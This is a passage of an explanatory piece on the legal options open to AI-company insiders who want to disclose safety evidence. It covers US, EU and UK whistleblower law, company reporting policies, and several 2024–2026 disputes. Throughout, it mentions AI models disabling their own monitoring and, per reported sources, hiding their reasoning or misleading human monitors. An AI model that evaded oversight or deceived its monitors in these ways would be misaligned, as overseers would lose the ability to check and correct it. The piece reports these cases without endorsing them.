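No American statute gives employees of private AI companies general protection for giving documents to a journalist. California's SB 53 does not list the public among the recipients of protected disclosures, although Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes it as protecting covered employees who "warn the public". The engineer can give an interview about her opinions and anything the company has already published. Federal labour law also lets most staff below management discuss their working conditions with the press. Describing the transcript in any detail would probably breach her contract, and handing it over would also risk a trade secret claim.

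A newspaper that published a leaked transcript would have a good defence, even though the insider who supplied it might have none. In 2001 the Supreme Court held in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* that a radio host could not be punished for broadcasting an illegally recorded phone call about a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording.

Federal employees are freer than company staff to talk to reporters. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a journalist about a plan to cut security on long flights, because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure. The same protection could cover a tester at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) who reveals a danger found in the centre's own unclassified tests. It probably doesn't cover transcripts that a developer supplied in confidence, because a statute makes it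 a crime for federal employees to reveal companies' trade secrets.

Frances Haugen combined these routes in 2021. She copied tens of thousands of pages of Facebook's internal research, and her lawyers filed complaints with the SEC and gave redacted copies to Congress. She had also shared documents with the *Wall Street Journal*, for which she had far less legal protection. Facebook did not sue her. Many news organisations eventually had the same documents, so they could check one another's interpretations, and Facebook could not deny that the research existed, though it could dispute what they said it showed.

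### Europe's broader protection

An engineer doing the same job in Dublin or Paris would have more options. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation for the report. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and may report it inside the company or directly to an authority.

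The directive protects reports of breaches, but not all reports of danger. In practice, this gap may be small for the most capable models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. An alarming transcript that the company ignored would be evidence that it had breached that duty.

The directive is also clearer than American law about documents. A person who reasonably believes that a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret. She is also not liable for how she acquired the information, unless acquiring it was itself a crime, such as hacking. These rules do not cover classified information or legally privileged material.

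In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the Act. People can write in any official EU language, attach files in any relevant format and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. No figures on its use appear to be public. Anyone in the world can send a report, including the engineer in San Francisco, but a European court could probably do little if an American company fired her in California.

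Europe also protects some disclosures to the public, which American law almost never does for company staff. One of these conditions must hold:

- She has already reported to an authority, directly or after trying inside the company, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The authority usually has three months to respond and can take six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
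- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably fail, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

A transcript of a model disabling its monitoring could meet the second condition if the company were about to release that model. The condition would be harder to meet if the run were six months old and the company had retired the model. Publishing the whole transcript would need more justification than publishing the relevant pages, because the insider must believe that what she discloses is necessary.

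Google DeepMind and AISI are in Britain, where the directive doesn't apply. British employment law protects workers who reveal a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. It protects disclosures to the press only under strict conditions, including that the worker does not act for personal gain. It doesn't protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, such as a breach of the Official Secrets Act by AISI staff.

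### Staff with a security clearance

A person who holds a classified transcript can lawfully give it to the right inspector general, a federal agency's internal watchdog, but not to a journalist or to a lawyer who lacks a security clearance. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern", which includes a serious problem or a breach of the law in an intelligence activity. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

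If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible or doesn't pass it on accurately, the employee can contact the committees directly. She must first tell the agency head through the inspector general and follow instructions on handling the material securely. She can include the classified records themselves because everyone who receives them has permission to read them.

The route has two weaknesses for AI testing. The law excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", and an official could classify a dispute about how dangerous a model is as one of these. Agency heads have also withheld complaints. In 2019 the inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it because the Justice Department advised that it fell outside the law's definition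 of an urgent concern. He handed it over only after a subpoena and a public row.

Cleared staff at a body outside the intelligence agencies, such as CAISSI, would normally go to the inspector general of their own department. None of these routes leads to publication unless officials declassify the record.

### Company policies and outside help

Legal rights are of limited use to employees who don't know about them or don't trust the person receiving their complaint. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, from late 2025, calls the policy general, with few specific guarantees. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any dispute over the complaint. An outside law firm reporting to independent directors would reduce this conflict of interest.

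Anthropic was then about to publish its own policy, the second from a major AI company. It had already promised in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. That promise protects criticism, but staff must still keep confidential records private.

Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, an advocacy and support group, wants companies to publish how often staff use their reporting channels and what happens to the reports. At the time of Transformer's article, OpenAI had not committed to this and it was unclear whether Anthropic would. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell a company with few problems from one whose staff are afraid to report them. A low number of reports could still mean either, unless the company also surveyed staff on whether they trusted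 the channels.

Koch's group also runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders ask independent experts questions without sharing confidential material. The engineer could ask whether a model that disables its monitor during routine work is a known and harmless fault. Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he did not name, had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for public whistleblowing policies.

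Retaliation is hard to prove, whatever protections a policy offers. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

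### The exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign although he had nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. Sam Altman said he had not known about the provision on vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature. OpenAI released former staff from the promise and let them keep their equity.

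In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The following month, insiders said OpenAI's agreements also appeared to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. The company denied this.

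In the dispute over equity, anyone could read the provisions in the signed documents. If former employees had only described them, the company could have said for months that the employees had misunderstood.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers. Common Dreams names them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A longer *Journal* report, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives both sides' accounts.

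OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The inquiry followed a 1 September article in The Information, a technology news site, which claimed that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. Balesni says investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, as the suspected leaker. They asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some were set to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

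The researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company and say nobody told them in writing what they were accused of mishandling. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from a proposal before sending it to him. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with the outside investigators. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had no problem with the access itself and that the unapproved use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

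Outsiders can't settle this with what either side has released. OpenAI has not published its findings, perhaps for legitimate legal reasons, and the best evidence in the researchers' favour may have been lost with the disappearing messages. Zvi observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. Their belief rests largely on OpenAI's past conduct, which is a reason for suspicion but weak evidence of what the messages contained.

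The law would do little to protect the three for anything they told Greenblatt. A safety researcher at another organisation is the person they would most naturally consult, but neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal act covers disclosures to him, because he is not a regulator, a legislator, a superior or their lawyer. They have a better argument about their complaints inside OpenAI. Balesni told a board member and a senior executive that he feared new designs would make models impossible to monitor. If a court accepted that he had reported a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, and that this contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway.

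In a letter to the board, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models, and set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups. A research leader at OpenAI wrote that the company "strongly agreed". Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If he is right, the embedded evaluators will learn less from interviewing staff, whatever their contracts allow.

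### Resignations, emails and anonymous sources

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI the same week news of the dismissals broke. According to Zvi's commentary on Robinson's resignation essay, Robinson had led the writing of the company's safety reports and overseen them for 12 major launches. He was therefore probably among the people who knew best what those reports included and left out.

In the essay, which is about OpenAI's culture, Robinson writes that in three and a half years he never, as far as he knows, met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. On *The Ezra Klein Show* he argued that nobody yet knows how to align AI systems, however much money companies spend. The claim about hiring is easy to check in principle, since OpenAI could name any employee with that experience. His job lends weight to his judgement that companies are not careful enough,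 but it comes with no record for readers to examine.

The *New York Times* came closer to raw material on 29 September, when it reported on internal emails it had seen. A dated email can show who knew about a problem and when, but it is still one employee's account of what a model did, and readers depend on the newspaper's choice of passages.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises a 24 November Axios report on unreleased models at the two companies, which cited more than two dozen sources. The sources described internal models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. They said that in some tests the systems were difficult or at times impossible to control. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow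 releases.

Two dozen sources are much better than one, especially if they work at different companies and saw different tests. But if 15 of them heard about the same run in the same meeting, their agreement adds little. Readers also can't tell whether "impossible" describes one run in 10,000 or half of all runs, or whether testers had switched off the usual safeguards. The most striking quotation, that smarter models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", is a prediction, not a test result. The part about hidden reasoning is plausible, given what OpenAI had already admitted about Astra's chain of thought.

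Nearly everything insiders gave the public in 2026 was testimony of this kind, partly because of the law. Staff can most safely give documents to officials and lawyers, who mostly keep them confidential, while the press gets what staff are willing to say from memory. Staff who fear a lawsuit also leave out details that would let others check their testimony, such as the model's name, the date and the number of runs, because these are confidential and could identify them.

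Testimony can still persuade people. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, told the *Journal* that METR's written report on the Hugging Face attack was "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" for him, and he resigned with a public warning days later. After the Axios article, Representative Casar said Americans deserved "to hear directly from these employees". Witnesses at a hearing would make their claims under their own names and could be prosecuted for lying, but they would still be describing records that nobody else in the room had read.

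An insider can make those records easier to obtain without taking any of them. The engineer in San Francisco could tell the attorney general's office the date of the run, the name of the system that stores the logs and how many similar runs she knows of. The office could then subpoena that transcript and those of all other runs from the same week, which would show how often the model had switched off its monitor.
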